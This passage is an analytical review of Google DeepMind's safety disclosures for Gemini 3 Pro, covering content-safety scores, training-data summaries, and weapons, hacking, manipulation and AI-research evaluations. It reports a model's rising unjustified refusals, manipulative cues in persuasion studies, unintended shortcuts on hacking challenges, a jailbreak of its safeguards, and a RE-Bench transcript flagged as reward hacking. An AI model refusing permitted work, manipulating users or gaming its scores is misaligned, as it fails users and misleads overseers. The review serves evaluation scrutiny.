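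SB 53 also largely settles the argument over what counts as "deployment". Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available for others to use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company could claim that exception for an "experimental" release, but the claim would be weak for a model that hundreds of millions of people can use.

There are signs that EU rules influenced how Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro. The FSF report uses the code's vocabulary when it refers to the company's "systemic risk assessment and mitigation processes". Google DeepMind also added its manipulation CCL in September 2025, the month after the Act's duties began, and manipulation is one of the four main risks in METR's template. But these similarities do not explain why Google published the results on launch day, and neither document attributes the timing to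 any law. The parliamentarians' letter, months of bad press and the approaching Californian deadline all gave Google reasons to publish sooner, but the documents do not show which of them mattered.

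## What does the model card say about ordinary safety and training data?

On Google DeepMind's automated tests, Gemini 3 Pro broke Google's content rules less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro when answering text prompts. It did worse with images and refused more requests without good reason. The model card gives only the differences between the two models' results, so readers can't tell how often either one produces harmful content. Google DeepMind describes the training data more fully than in earlier cards, but neither this card nor Google's later EU summary of the data names any dataset.

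### The safety table

Google's content rules forbid child sexual abuse material, hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material, medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus, and dangerous content such as instructions for causing real-world harm. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro against these rules during development and published five results.

| Automated test | What it measures | Change from Gemini 2.5 Pro | Better or worse? |
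|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-text safety | Rule violations in answers to text | -10.4% | Better |
| Multilingual safety | Rule violations across several languages | +0.2% | Slightly worse |
| Image-to-text safety | Rule violations in answers to images | +3.1% | Worse |
| Tone | How objective the model sounds when it refuses | +7.9% | Better |
| Unjustified refusals | Refusals of borderline requests that it could safely answer | +3.7% | Worse |

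The card uses green for improvements and red for regressions, and all three regressions are also labelled "non-egregious". Without the colours, the table is hard to read, because Google DeepMind explains what a plus sign means for tone but not for safety. That explanation is in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025), where a decrease in a safety score means fewer violations. A footnote in the Gemini 3 Pro card still refers to the Flash-Lite card, so Google DeepMind probably adapted the older text and accidentally left out the explanation.

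The row on unjustified refusals is the easiest to misread. Google DeepMind says the test measures the model's "ability to respond to borderline prompts while remaining safe", which suggests that a higher score is better. Google DeepMind's later card, *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026), uses the same description but adds "Lower is better" and calls an increase a regression.

Google DeepMind concludes that Gemini 3 Pro "outperforms" its predecessor on both safety and tone and still has few unjustified refusals. Two of the three safety scores got worse, so the safety claim holds only if the improvement on text outweighs them. That is a reasonable view, and a simple average of the three scores improved by 2.4 points, but Google DeepMind doesn't say how it weighed them. It also uses almost the same sentence for other models. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* says that Gemini 3.1 Pro "outperforms" Gemini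 3 Pro on safety, even though text violations rose by 0.10%.

### What the table cannot show

The biggest omission is the absolute violation rates. The figures in the table are changes in percentage points, as the 2026 Flash-Lite card makes explicit. If Model A's violation rate fell from 10.9% to 0.5% of test answers and Model B's fell from 60.4% to 50%, both developers could report a change of -10.4%, although Model B would still break the rules 100 times as often as Model A.

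If the scores are simple rates, the published changes imply some minimums, because a rate can't fall below zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro must have violated the rules on at least 10.4% of the text prompts. Gemini 3 Pro must have violated them on at least 3.1% of the image prompts and wrongly refused at least 3.7% of the borderline prompts. These minimums don't show how the models behave in everyday use, because safety tests often concentrate on difficult requests and the automated grader makes mistakes.

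Google DeepMind also leaves out the number of prompts, which readers would need to tell a real change from chance. If each model answered 500 image prompts and violated the rules about 10% of the time, the margin of error on the difference between them would be roughly 3.7 points, so a rise of 3.1 points could be noise. With 5,000 prompts, the margin would be about 1.2 points, and the same rise would very likely be a real deterioration.

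Google DeepMind says it expects some variation in the results, so its staff review the answers that the automated tests flag. They found the losses were "overwhelmingly" either false positives or not egregious. This is somewhat reassuring, but Google DeepMind doesn't define "egregious" or say how many serious cases remained. It gave more detail in the 2025 Flash-Lite card, where it said the losses mostly involved explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content in creative work such as historical fiction. Mowshowitz made fun of the "non-egregious" label in his review *Gemini 3*, though he agreed with Google DeepMind that the text test matters most. The label makes even less sense for unjustified refusals, where the model's error is to say too little.

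Readers also cannot combine the table with older ones to see a longer trend. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reports that text violations were 8.6 points lower than for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google DeepMind has changed its tests since then and warns that results from different cards are not directly comparable, so this drop cannot be added to the 10.4-point drop for Gemini 3 Pro to get a total improvement of 19 points.

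Keeping the prompts secret is reasonable because a developer could train a model to pass a test whose questions are public. That reason doesn't apply to violation rates or sample sizes, but Google DeepMind still left both out of its *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) six months later.

The table also has no figures for Deep Think, and the card's one sentence on the mode's content safety seems to have been added after launch. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page still lists 18 November 2025 as the card's last update, so the page probably doesn't reflect a later revision.

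### Human red teaming and child safety

Specialist teams outside the model's development team also tried to make Gemini 3 Pro break the rules. Google DeepMind reports that the model's content safety, including child safety, was similar to or better than that of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The teams also searched more widely than before for problems that Google's strict policies don't cover, and found "no egregious concerns".

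These findings don't necessarily conflict with the worse automated score on images, because people searching for weaknesses may try things that aren't in a fixed set of prompts. But the card doesn't give the number of testers, the time they spent or their success rate, so readers can't judge how much the human results should offset the automated ones.

The card mentions a pass mark only for child safety. It says Gemini 3 Pro "satisfied required launch thresholds" developed by Google's expert teams, but Google DeepMind publishes neither the thresholds nor the model's scores. Readers therefore can't tell whether the thresholds allow any violations or how easily the model passed. Google has good reason not to publish child-safety prompts, but a pass rate would reveal much less.

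The 2025 cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash-Lite described two further checks. People outside the development team ran "assurance evaluations" and withheld their prompts from the developers to keep them from tuning the model to the test. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council also conducted a review, in which it saw those results and "made release decisions".

The Gemini 3 Pro card mentions neither check and refers only to "Ethics & Safety Reviews" before release. Google DeepMind may have followed the same process and described it more briefly, but readers of the earlier cards knew which body decided on a release.

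### Jailbreaks and long conversations

Google DeepMind names jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, as one of two main risks for Gemini 3 Pro. It says the model resists them better than Gemini 2.5 Pro but that they are "still an open research problem". It gives no success rate for either model. Mowshowitz reports that Pliny, a well-known jailbreaker, broke Gemini 3 Pro's safeguards right away, and adds that this happens with every new model. This confirms the risk but doesn't show whether Gemini 3 Pro is harder to jailbreak than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

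The other risk is "possible degradation in multi-turn conversations". Google DeepMind doesn't say whether the model's safety or the quality of its answers gets worse, or how long a conversation has to be before this happens. Safety seems more likely, because the warning appears under "Risks and Mitigations". If so, single-prompt tests would miss the problem, and the company doesn't say whether the automated tests included long conversations.

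These differ from the main safety limitations in the May 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were over-refusals and a tone that could seem "preachy". Google DeepMind doesn't list over-refusal as a main risk for Gemini 3 Pro, even though unjustified refusals rose by 3.7 points. Mowshowitz found the rise disappointing, because Gemini models had long refused too much, and guessed that Google was mainly being cautious.

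### Training data and architecture

Gemini 3 Pro is a "sparse mixture-of-experts" model, which means it contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Developers can therefore make such a model larger without a matching rise in the cost of running it. Google DeepMind says changes to the architecture contributed to the model's better performance, but it doesn't describe those changes or disclose the model's size or the computing power used to train it.

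Google DeepMind trained the model on text, code, images, audio and video. It then trained it further on examples of instructions, human preferences between answers, and problems that require several steps of reasoning, including mathematical proofs. The card lists six sources of data:

- public datasets that anyone can download
- web pages that crawlers collected
- data that Google licensed commercially
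- data from users of Google's products, including their interactions with the model
- data that Google acquired or produced in its business, or got from its workforce
- synthetic data, which AI models generated.

Google DeepMind says it removed duplicates, filtered for quality and safety, and honoured robots.txt, a file that website owners use to tell crawlers which pages to avoid. It doesn't say how much data came from each source or which Google products supplied user data.

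In the card's introduction, Google DeepMind promises "more essential information" than in earlier cards, particularly on training data, distribution and intended uses. The card does give more information on training data than the May 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which mentioned public web documents but not licensed, synthetic or general user data. On safety testing, which the promise doesn't cover, Google DeepMind dropped the explanation of the safety scores and the account of who made release decisions.

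### The EU training summary

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, using the form in the Commission's July 2025 *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. According to datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open-data site, this summary must accompany any model that enters the EU market after the Act's duties take effect, so Google's was due at launch.

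Three weeks after the launch, the digital-policy group Open Future had seen no such summary. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), the group quoted the card's full list of sources and argued that the list fell far short of the detail the form requires. It made the same complaint about OpenAI and Mistral.

Google later completed the form. AIAL, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, has archived a copy of Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026). The copy is marked "v1", lists 2 July 2026 as the date of its last update, and covers the whole "Gemini 3 Pro family". Google may have published an earlier text, but it completed this one more than seven months after releasing Gemini 3 Pro and almost four months after shutting the model down on its API.

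The summary names no datasets, as Google's answers to the most relevant questions show.

| What the form asks for | Google's answer |
|---|---|
| A list of large public datasets | Data from sectors "such as educational, government, legal, and research" |
| Private datasets from third parties, other than commercially licensed ones | None are publicly known; subjects include education, scientific reasoning and mathematics |
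| The most relevant website domains crawled | Public websites in the same four sectors |
| Services that supplied user data | Google products, with Gemini Apps chats as the example |
| Models that generated synthetic data | The public Gemini 3 family; Google "may" also use internal models |

The summary still adds some details to the card. Google selected the largest size band for text, more than 10 trillion tokens, and explained how publishers can keep their sites out of Gemini's training. But publishers and authors can't tell from the summary whether Google used a particular site or collection, even though the EU requires such summaries partly to help copyright holders enforce their rights.

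Covering the whole family in one document also makes it unclear which models the answers apply to. Google says it used publicly available Gemini 3 models to generate synthetic data. That is plausible for later models in the family but can't be true of Gemini 3 Pro's original training, because no Gemini 3 model was public before it. AIAL criticises Google in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* for using single documents for broad families despite significant differences.

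AIAL grades these summaries with a method that Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) describe in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives Google's summary for Gemini 3 Pro a C+ for transparency and a C for usefulness. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.2 gets C+ and D+, and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5 gets C and D+. Pleias, a smaller developer, gets A+ on both measures for its Baguettotron and Monad models, so a developer can complete the form much more fully than these three did.

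Google disclosed little about public datasets, which isn't apparent from the overall grade. AIAL's *Gemma 4* (2026) assesses a Google summary that is nearly identical to the one for Gemini 3 Pro. The summary's section on public data sources scores about 7% for transparency and zero for usefulness, because Google describes sectors where the form requires a list of datasets. AIAL cites a Euractiv report that the AI Office is now investigating whether developers' summaries comply.

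## How did Google judge the risks of weapons, hacking and manipulation?

Google DeepMind ran its own tests in each domain, then had experts judge how much real harm the results implied. Gemini 3 Pro met an alert threshold only in cybersecurity, where it solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges. Google DeepMind still placed the model below the CCL because it failed a newer, harder test, about which the company has published very little. The CBRN verdict depends mainly on how experts interpreted the model's answers. For manipulation, Google DeepMind relied on a study of 610 people, too few to rule out a moderate rise in the model's influence.

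### Testing for help with weapons

For CBRN, Google DeepMind judges uplift against "reference scenarios" built from published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgement. It calls the resulting estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data.

The simplest internal tests were multiple-choice questions from outside benchmarks in biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind shuffled the answer options and asked each question several times so that luck or a bias toward the first option wouldn't distort the score. Gemini 3 Pro improved significantly on LAB-Bench, which covers practical research tasks in biology, but showed no significant change on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory protocols. A low score on such questions suggests that a model can't help an attacker much, but a high score is harder to interpret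 because the knowledge is "necessary, but not sufficient" for causing harm.

Experts also examined the model's answers to open-ended questions about a range of threats. The answers were mostly accurate, but they contained little that wasn't already on the web and lacked the detail that an actor with modest resources would need. Where the model did help, it mainly saved time.

For the red teaming, experts designed detailed scenarios and split them into stages. Each stage came with a short summary of what the internet alone would provide, and the experts tried to get more than that from Gemini 3 Pro. They found minimal uplift in all four domains. The model's answers in the nuclear domain were generally accurate and usable, but they counted as little uplift because they contained little that wasn't already on the web.

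That comparison is reasonable, since a model adds little danger by repeating what anyone can easily find. But it can understate how much the model helps a novice, who might need weeks to find what a specialist can find in minutes, or might miss it altogether. Google DeepMind doesn't say whose searching the baseline represents, how much time the model saved, or how large a saving would have changed the conclusion.

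It is also unclear whether the testers used a version of the model without safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) says the company tested that model's capabilities without the safeguards it later added. The company makes no such statement about its internal CBRN tests of Gemini 3 Pro. If safety training made Gemini 3 Pro leave out details, their absence would be weaker evidence that it lacked the knowledge, because a jailbreak might bring them out.

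The tests were broader than before. In August 2025, Google DeepMind had no open-ended internal assessment for chemistry. By November, its experts were assessing chemical risks as well as biological, radiological and nuclear ones.

### The laboratory trial

Written tests can't show whether someone could carry out the work by hand, so Google DeepMind considered early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories. The trial compared novices who had AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with novices who had only the internet. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Google helped to found, coordinated and partly funded the trial. Google DeepMind called the results "a useful signal" but published none of them. Mowshowitz objected that the trial tested an older model and that readers weren't given even that model's results.

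The final results probably appear in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It describes a randomised laboratory trial with the same kind of participants and the same comparison, and it lists the Frontier Model Forum as a funder. However, most of its authors belong to an organisation called Active Site, so the match is an inference from the design and funding.

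Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

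Very few people in either group completed the core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 (5.2%) did, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference well within chance. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but this result narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also tracked how far people got before they gave up or ran out of time, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps.

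Only nine people finished, so the main result is weak evidence that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. At the actual completion rates, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times.

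These figures give some support to Google DeepMind's caution about written tests. The models in the trial did well on biology benchmarks, yet novices who had them were no more likely to complete the core tasks. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial is much less informative about Gemini 3 Pro. Participants chose freely among three companies' models, and the newest Gemini model available was from the 2.5 series. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models. They also studied only novices, while the CCL extends to actors with medium resources, who might be able to recruit trained people. Google DeepMind's external testers reported that trained users were the ones who could save time with Gemini 3 Pro.

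Even a more precise estimate wouldn't show whether the uplift is too high, because Google DeepMind hasn't said how much is too much. That depends on how often attempts would succeed without AI. A 1.4-fold increase adds 0.4 successes per 10,000 attempts if one in 10,000 would have succeeded anyway, but 400 if one in ten would have.

### Why Gemini 3 Pro did not set off the CBRN warning

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think met the CBRN alert threshold in August 2025. Three months later, after Google DeepMind had rewritten the CCL, Gemini 3 Pro did not meet the threshold, although it did better than Deep Think on some of the same biology questions.

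| | August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | Low-resourced actors | Low to medium resourced actors |
| What the model provides | Significant assistance with dual-use scientific protocols | Uplift in reference scenarios |
| What follows | A substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event | Additional expected harm at severe scale |
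| Alert threshold | Met | Not met |
| CCL | Undecided at release, later judged not reached | Not reached |

The new wording covers more actors, which on its own would make the CCL easier to reach, but the change from ability to expected harm would make it harder. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a model can give much better technical help and still add little expected harm if most attackers would fail anyway. Google DeepMind had already pointed out in August that a real attack requires restricted materials and specialised skills, but it still put Deep Think at the alert threshold because the model had "enough technical knowledge" in certain scenarios and stages.

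Google DeepMind says the revised framework is "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". There is a good case for this, because the framework is meant to prevent severe harm, and a threshold based on knowledge alone could trigger warnings for models that make no practical difference. The results of Hong and colleagues also support this view, although they appeared after Google DeepMind had made its decision.

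Nobody outside the company can check the new calibration, because Google DeepMind has published neither the old alert threshold nor the new one. It also hasn't said whether Gemini 3 Pro would have met the old threshold, or whether Deep Think would have met the new one. Either answer would show how much of the change came from the rules and how much from the models. The multiple-choice results suggest that Gemini 3 Pro could answer biology questions at least as well as Deep Think, so it may well have met the old threshold. But the August judgement also relied on expert assessments that Google DeepMind hasn't published.

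Keeping the scenarios secret is justified, since a detailed account of where attackers get stuck would help them. But a yes-or-no answer about how each model does under the other set of rules wouldn't help an attacker.

Mowshowitz has a different objection. He thinks Google DeepMind is relying on models to lack tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people usually pick up by working in a laboratory. He accepts that this may protect the public for now. But he thinks the company is assuming that such knowledge will appear gradually and show up in its tests, and he doubts that it will. The laboratory trial partly addresses this concern because it measured practical performance directly. But it took eight weeks and used models that were out of date by the time the results came out, so a developer could not easily repeat it before every release. Google DeepMind says it is investing in such trials.

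The new threshold had little immediate effect on users, because Google DeepMind kept its CBRN safeguards in place. It made more difference to what the company had to justify, since the framework did not require a safety case for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind supported Deep Think's safeguards with an internal safety case but mentions none for Gemini 3 Pro.

Google took the same position on later models. In July 2026, Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) that the company's models had not yet reached the critical level. She added that Google would not launch a model that was reaching a CCL unless it had appropriate mitigations.

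### The hacking challenges

Google DeepMind's tests for the cyber CCL are meant to show how much a model would reduce the effort needed for high-impact attacks. Advanced attacks have traditionally required months of expert work, which has kept most people from attempting them. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) argues that the main danger of frontier AI in this field is that it could make the demanding stages of an attack easy.

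Google DeepMind's main test is a set of 50 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. The challenges cover reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and avoiding detection. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, they come from the private library of the company Pattern Labs, so models are unlikely to have seen them in training. Twelve of the 50 are "hard", meaning that they require several insights to be combined and are challenging even for experienced practitioners.

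Gemini models have improved quickly on these 12.

| Model | Hard challenges solved | Attempts at each hard challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (reported March 2025) | 1 of 12 | 10 to 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (reported August 2025) | 4 of 12 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 models (reported November 2025) | 6 of 12 | 50 to 200, depending on the model |
| Gemini 3 Pro (reported November 2025) | 11 of 12 | 75 |

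A challenge counts as solved if the model succeeds at least once, which is a generous standard. If attempts are independent and each has probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model with a 1% chance per attempt would have about a 53% chance of solving the challenge in 75 attempts. At 5% per attempt, the chance would be about 98%.

A generous standard suits an early warning, because an attacker can also run a model many times. But a model could score 11 out of 12 whether it nearly always succeeds or succeeds only once in 75 tries. The two would save an attacker very different amounts of money, and the less reliable one would be of little use against a real network that locks intruders out after a few failures. Google DeepMind doesn't give success rates per attempt, although its stated aim is to estimate "the average amount of cost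 reduction" the model would offer.

The increase from 6 to 11 also overstates how much the model itself improved. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro tools it had not given earlier models, including web search, a tool for reading long files and the ability to run Python on Windows systems. In an appendix, it says that these tools, longer step limits and "increased attempt budgets" helped Gemini 3 Pro, so the older models were not tested under exactly the same conditions.

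The claim about attempts is only partly right, because Gemini 3 Pro had more attempts than Deep Think or the 2.0 models but fewer than Gemini 2.5 Pro (100) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (200). If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, 2.5 Pro's 100 attempts would give about a 63% chance of at least one success, compared with 53% for Gemini 3 Pro's 75, so the number of attempts slightly favoured 2.5 Pro. The new tools and longer runs may explain some of the improvement, but Google DeepMind didn't report a run of Gemini 3 Pro without them.

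It was still right to provide good tools, since real attackers would use them too. Google DeepMind says it prioritizes measuring its newest models accurately over keeping the results comparable with those of older models.

On two of the 11 challenges, Gemini 3 Pro found a shortcut that the designers hadn't intended. Google DeepMind's experts studied the records of these attempts and concluded that the model could probably have succeeded in the intended way, so they counted both. Without them, the score would be 9. Google DeepMind doesn't mention rerunning the two challenges with the shortcuts closed, which would have been a firmer basis for that conclusion. Mowshowitz thinks Google DeepMind missed the point, because a model that passes a hacking test in an unplanned way is more worrying than one that follows the expected route.

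### How Google got from 11 out of 12 to "CCL not reached"

Gemini 3 Pro scored above the alert threshold. To decide whether it had also reached the CCL, Google DeepMind relied largely on 13 new challenges that it developed with the same outside partner. Each of the older challenges tests a single task, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability, while the new ones require the model to carry out a complete attack, for example by scouting a network, breaking into one machine, mapping what lies behind it and then breaking into another. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13.

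This is meaningful evidence, because a model that can't complete any realistic attack by itself probably can't replace a skilled attacker. Google also clearly needed a test on which Gemini 3 Pro didn't score close to the maximum. If the model had 75 attempts at each of these challenges too, and failed every time, its success rate on any one challenge is unlikely to be above about 4% per attempt.

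But a model can score zero on complete attacks and still provide the kind of uplift the CCL is about. Suppose an attack has four stages that each cost a criminal group $25,000 in expert labour, and a model can handle three of them. The model would score zero because it can't finish the attack, but a group that hired an expert for the remaining stage would pay $25,000 instead of $100,000. By the reasoning of Rodriguez and colleagues, that saving is what Google DeepMind should worry about.

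To rule this out, readers would need to know how far Gemini 3 Pro got in each of the 13 challenges. Google DeepMind does not report partial progress, calls the results preliminary and says it hopes to give more details later. Its experts reviewed the results before reaching a verdict, so they may have considered partial progress. They may also have had good reasons to think that the stages Gemini 3 Pro failed were the expensive ones, but the published case for the verdict includes neither an analysis of partial progress nor any such reasons.

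Mowshowitz sees a pattern in which, once a model passes the old test, the company points to a new one without showing it. He believes that Gemini 3 Pro probably gives attackers substantial uplift and that Google is playing this down. His evidence is indirect, since it comes partly from Anthropic's reports of real cyberattacks involving Anthropic's own models. His complaint about the unseen test is harder to dismiss, because much of Google's verdict depends on that test.

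Google DeepMind also dropped its other cyber tests, saying they "add little signal" beyond the main set. One was a separate suite of autonomous hacking tasks. In August, Google DeepMind had reported that Deep Think solved nearly all of the suite's easy tasks and all of the medium ones, but only 3 of the 13 hard ones (which are not the 13 new challenges). The hard tasks therefore still left plenty of room to measure improvement, and a result for Gemini 3 Pro would have given readers a second comparison with an earlier model.

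Google DeepMind says in its summary that Gemini 3 Pro "continues" to meet an alert threshold that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached first, but in the detailed results it says the score of 11 "takes Gemini 3 Pro above the alert threshold", as if the model had just crossed it. Both statements could be true if the revised framework came with a new threshold, as it did for CBRN, but Google DeepMind doesn't give a number for either version.

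Google DeepMind kept cyber safeguards in place. They are meant to block answers that would help with an attack "in a concrete way" while allowing textbook material, defensive work and analysis of exploits that are already public.

The margin below the CCL appears to have shrunk since then. Google DeepMind says Gemini 3.1 Pro had greater cyber capabilities than Gemini 3 Pro but still fell short of the CCL, according to a passage from the newer model's card copied by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' documents.

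### Measuring manipulation

Google DeepMind calls its manipulation CCL exploratory. To assess it, the company measured how often the model used manipulative techniques (propensity) and how much it changed people's minds and actions (efficacy). The verdict depends mainly on efficacy, because the CCL is about what someone could achieve by misusing the model.

For the efficacy study, Google DeepMind recruited 610 people in the UK through Prolific, an online research platform. Of these, 421 talked to a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them of a particular position and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189, the control group, read flashcards with common arguments for or against a position. Participants scored their opinion before and after. Google DeepMind also measured whether they were willing to sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

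On most measures, both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro had significantly more influence than the flashcards. Google DeepMind found no significant difference between the two models and concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was not near the alert threshold.

There are two problems with drawing the verdict from these results. First, Google DeepMind reports the effects as odds ratios, which compare the odds of a change in the chatbot group with the odds in the flashcard group. Mowshowitz quotes two of them, 3.44 and 3.57, and notes that they could describe almost any level of success. If flashcards persuaded 2% of readers, an odds ratio of 3.5 would mean the chatbot persuaded about 7%. If flashcards persuaded 40%, the chatbot would have persuaded 70%. The CCL requires a "substantial" change, and readers can't judge whether a change is substantial without the underlying rates.

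The other problem is that the study was small. The two groups add up to exactly 610, so the two models, and perhaps several versions of Gemini 3 Pro, seem to have shared the 421 people in the chatbot group. If each model had half of them and changed the minds of roughly half of those people, the gap between the models would have to be about 10 percentage points to be statistically significant. If Gemini 3 Pro had been 7 points more persuasive than its predecessor, the study would probably have missed it. "No significant difference" therefore means that any increase was probably not very large.

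Mowshowitz also criticises the study's design because Google DeepMind changed several things at once. The chatbot group talked with a model that had a persuasive goal and was equipped with manipulative techniques, while the control group had only flashcards. The study therefore can't show how much the manipulation added to ordinary persuasion. This is less of a problem for the CCL, since a malicious user would combine everything that works.

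### More manipulation, but no more effect?

The propensity results were less favourable to Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind had models talk to simulated users and counted the manipulative cues in their replies. Gemini 3 Pro used such cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when its only instruction was to help the user reach a decision. Google DeepMind said it saw no evidence that this made the model more effective, and promised to monitor the behaviour and look into further safeguards. Google DeepMind didn't publish the rates, which Mowshowitz called "maddening and alarming". He assumed the numbers must look bad.

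Four months later, Google DeepMind researchers published some manipulation rates in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which covers nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative cue when the researchers told it to use them. The rate was 8.8% when they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attempts to turn people against a group.

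These rates are not alarming in the way Mowshowitz expected. But he asked how much more often Gemini 3 Pro manipulates than its predecessor, and that is still unknown because Akbulut and colleagues tested only Gemini 3 Pro.

Their results support Google DeepMind's decision to measure frequency and effect separately. The model used far more manipulative cues when instructed to, yet on most measures it was no more persuasive. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it disparaged others or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These correlations can't show that any particular cue causes the effect, and the researchers did not adjust them for the number of comparisons they made.

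Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation wrongs people by bypassing their reasoning, whether or not it changes their minds. By their account, the extra manipulation is therefore not harmless even without an effect, and developers should evaluate and mitigate attempts as well. Google DeepMind set its CCL by outcomes alone, so a model could become more manipulative without getting closer to it.

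The larger project also shows how narrow the November study was. Gemini 3 Pro had its strongest effects in conversations about investments, weaker ones on public policy and the weakest on health. Results in India often differed from those in the UK and the US. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that a test in one field or country may not predict the result in another. The November study covered only people in the UK, and its use of petitions and donations suggests that it covered only public policy. Google DeepMind may therefore have based its judgment at launch on a field where the model was less persuasive than it was on investments.

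All of these studies involve small stakes, because researchers can't ethically cause the severe harm that the CCL describes. In the policy experiments, participants could give away at most a bonus of about £3. The conversations were also short. Mowshowitz thinks it is worth testing short chats with users who know they are in an experiment, but that these don't match the threat he has in mind. He quotes Peter Barnett, who mocks people for dismissing AI "superpersuasion" as science fiction while planning to let an AI adviser draft their emails, manage their schedule and offer life advice. Researchers can learn little about such an assistant's influence from a single chat with an unfamiliar chatbot.

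## How did Google judge the risks of automated AI research and misalignment?

Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro could neither do the work of an AI research team nor reliably evade human oversight. The evidence that it couldn't do a research team's work is fairly strong. The company also inferred from this evidence that the model couldn't substantially speed up AI progress, but that inference is weaker. The misalignment tests measured whether the model could successfully pursue a hidden aim, not whether it had one. Gemini 3 Pro also recognised some of the tests as tests. Google DeepMind found no case of the model deliberately underperforming, but that finding rests on spot checks of an unstated number of transcripts.

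### The two CCLs for AI research

A model reaches the automation CCL if it could replace any Google team working to improve AI, at about the same cost as the team. It reaches the acceleration CCL if its use has already made AI progress substantially faster.

Google DeepMind based these definitions on four worries. Malicious actors could find it easier to develop dangerous AI. Developers could come to depend on AI assistants that subtly subvert their work. A large lead in automated research could destabilise relations between states or concentrate economic power. AI could also improve faster than institutions can adapt. Because none of this has happened before, the company didn't try to estimate the expected harm, though it had done so for CBRN. Instead, it used overall judgement to set both CCLs at the point where it saw a need for stronger safeguards.

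### How RE-Bench works

The main test was RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research tasks that Wijk and colleagues published in 2024. Each would take a human engineer several hours. One task, for example, is to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model. A score of 1 means that the model did as well as a human-written reference solution.

Google DeepMind left out two tasks that require internet access and ran Gemini 3 Pro 24 times on each of the other five, for up to two hours per run. To estimate what the model could do in 32 hours, Google DeepMind repeatedly drew 16 of the 24 runs at random and took the best score from each draw. This imitates a developer who runs the model 16 times and keeps the best result. The Scaling Law Experiment doesn't give the model its score, so the model can't select its best run, and Google DeepMind used the average instead.

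As with the hacking challenges, the best of many attempts can be far better than a typical one. If each draw could include the same run more than once, as is usual with this method, the best of the 24 runs would appear in about half of the draws. Scoring the best attempt is a fair way to measure the model's usefulness on tasks where people can check results quickly, but it overstates its usefulness on research where checking is slow. In one transcript, Gemini 3 Pro planned an extra scoring attempt "to perhaps get a lucky low validation loss", which Google DeepMind lists as an example of reward hacking, or chasing a score at the expense of the task's purpose.

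### The RE-Bench results

Gemini 3 Pro scored roughly twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on the Scaling Law Experiment and on Optimize LLM Foundry, which involves speeding up a script. It did about as well as they had on the other three tasks. Google DeepMind judged the total score to be "substantially below the alert threshold" but published neither the total nor the threshold.

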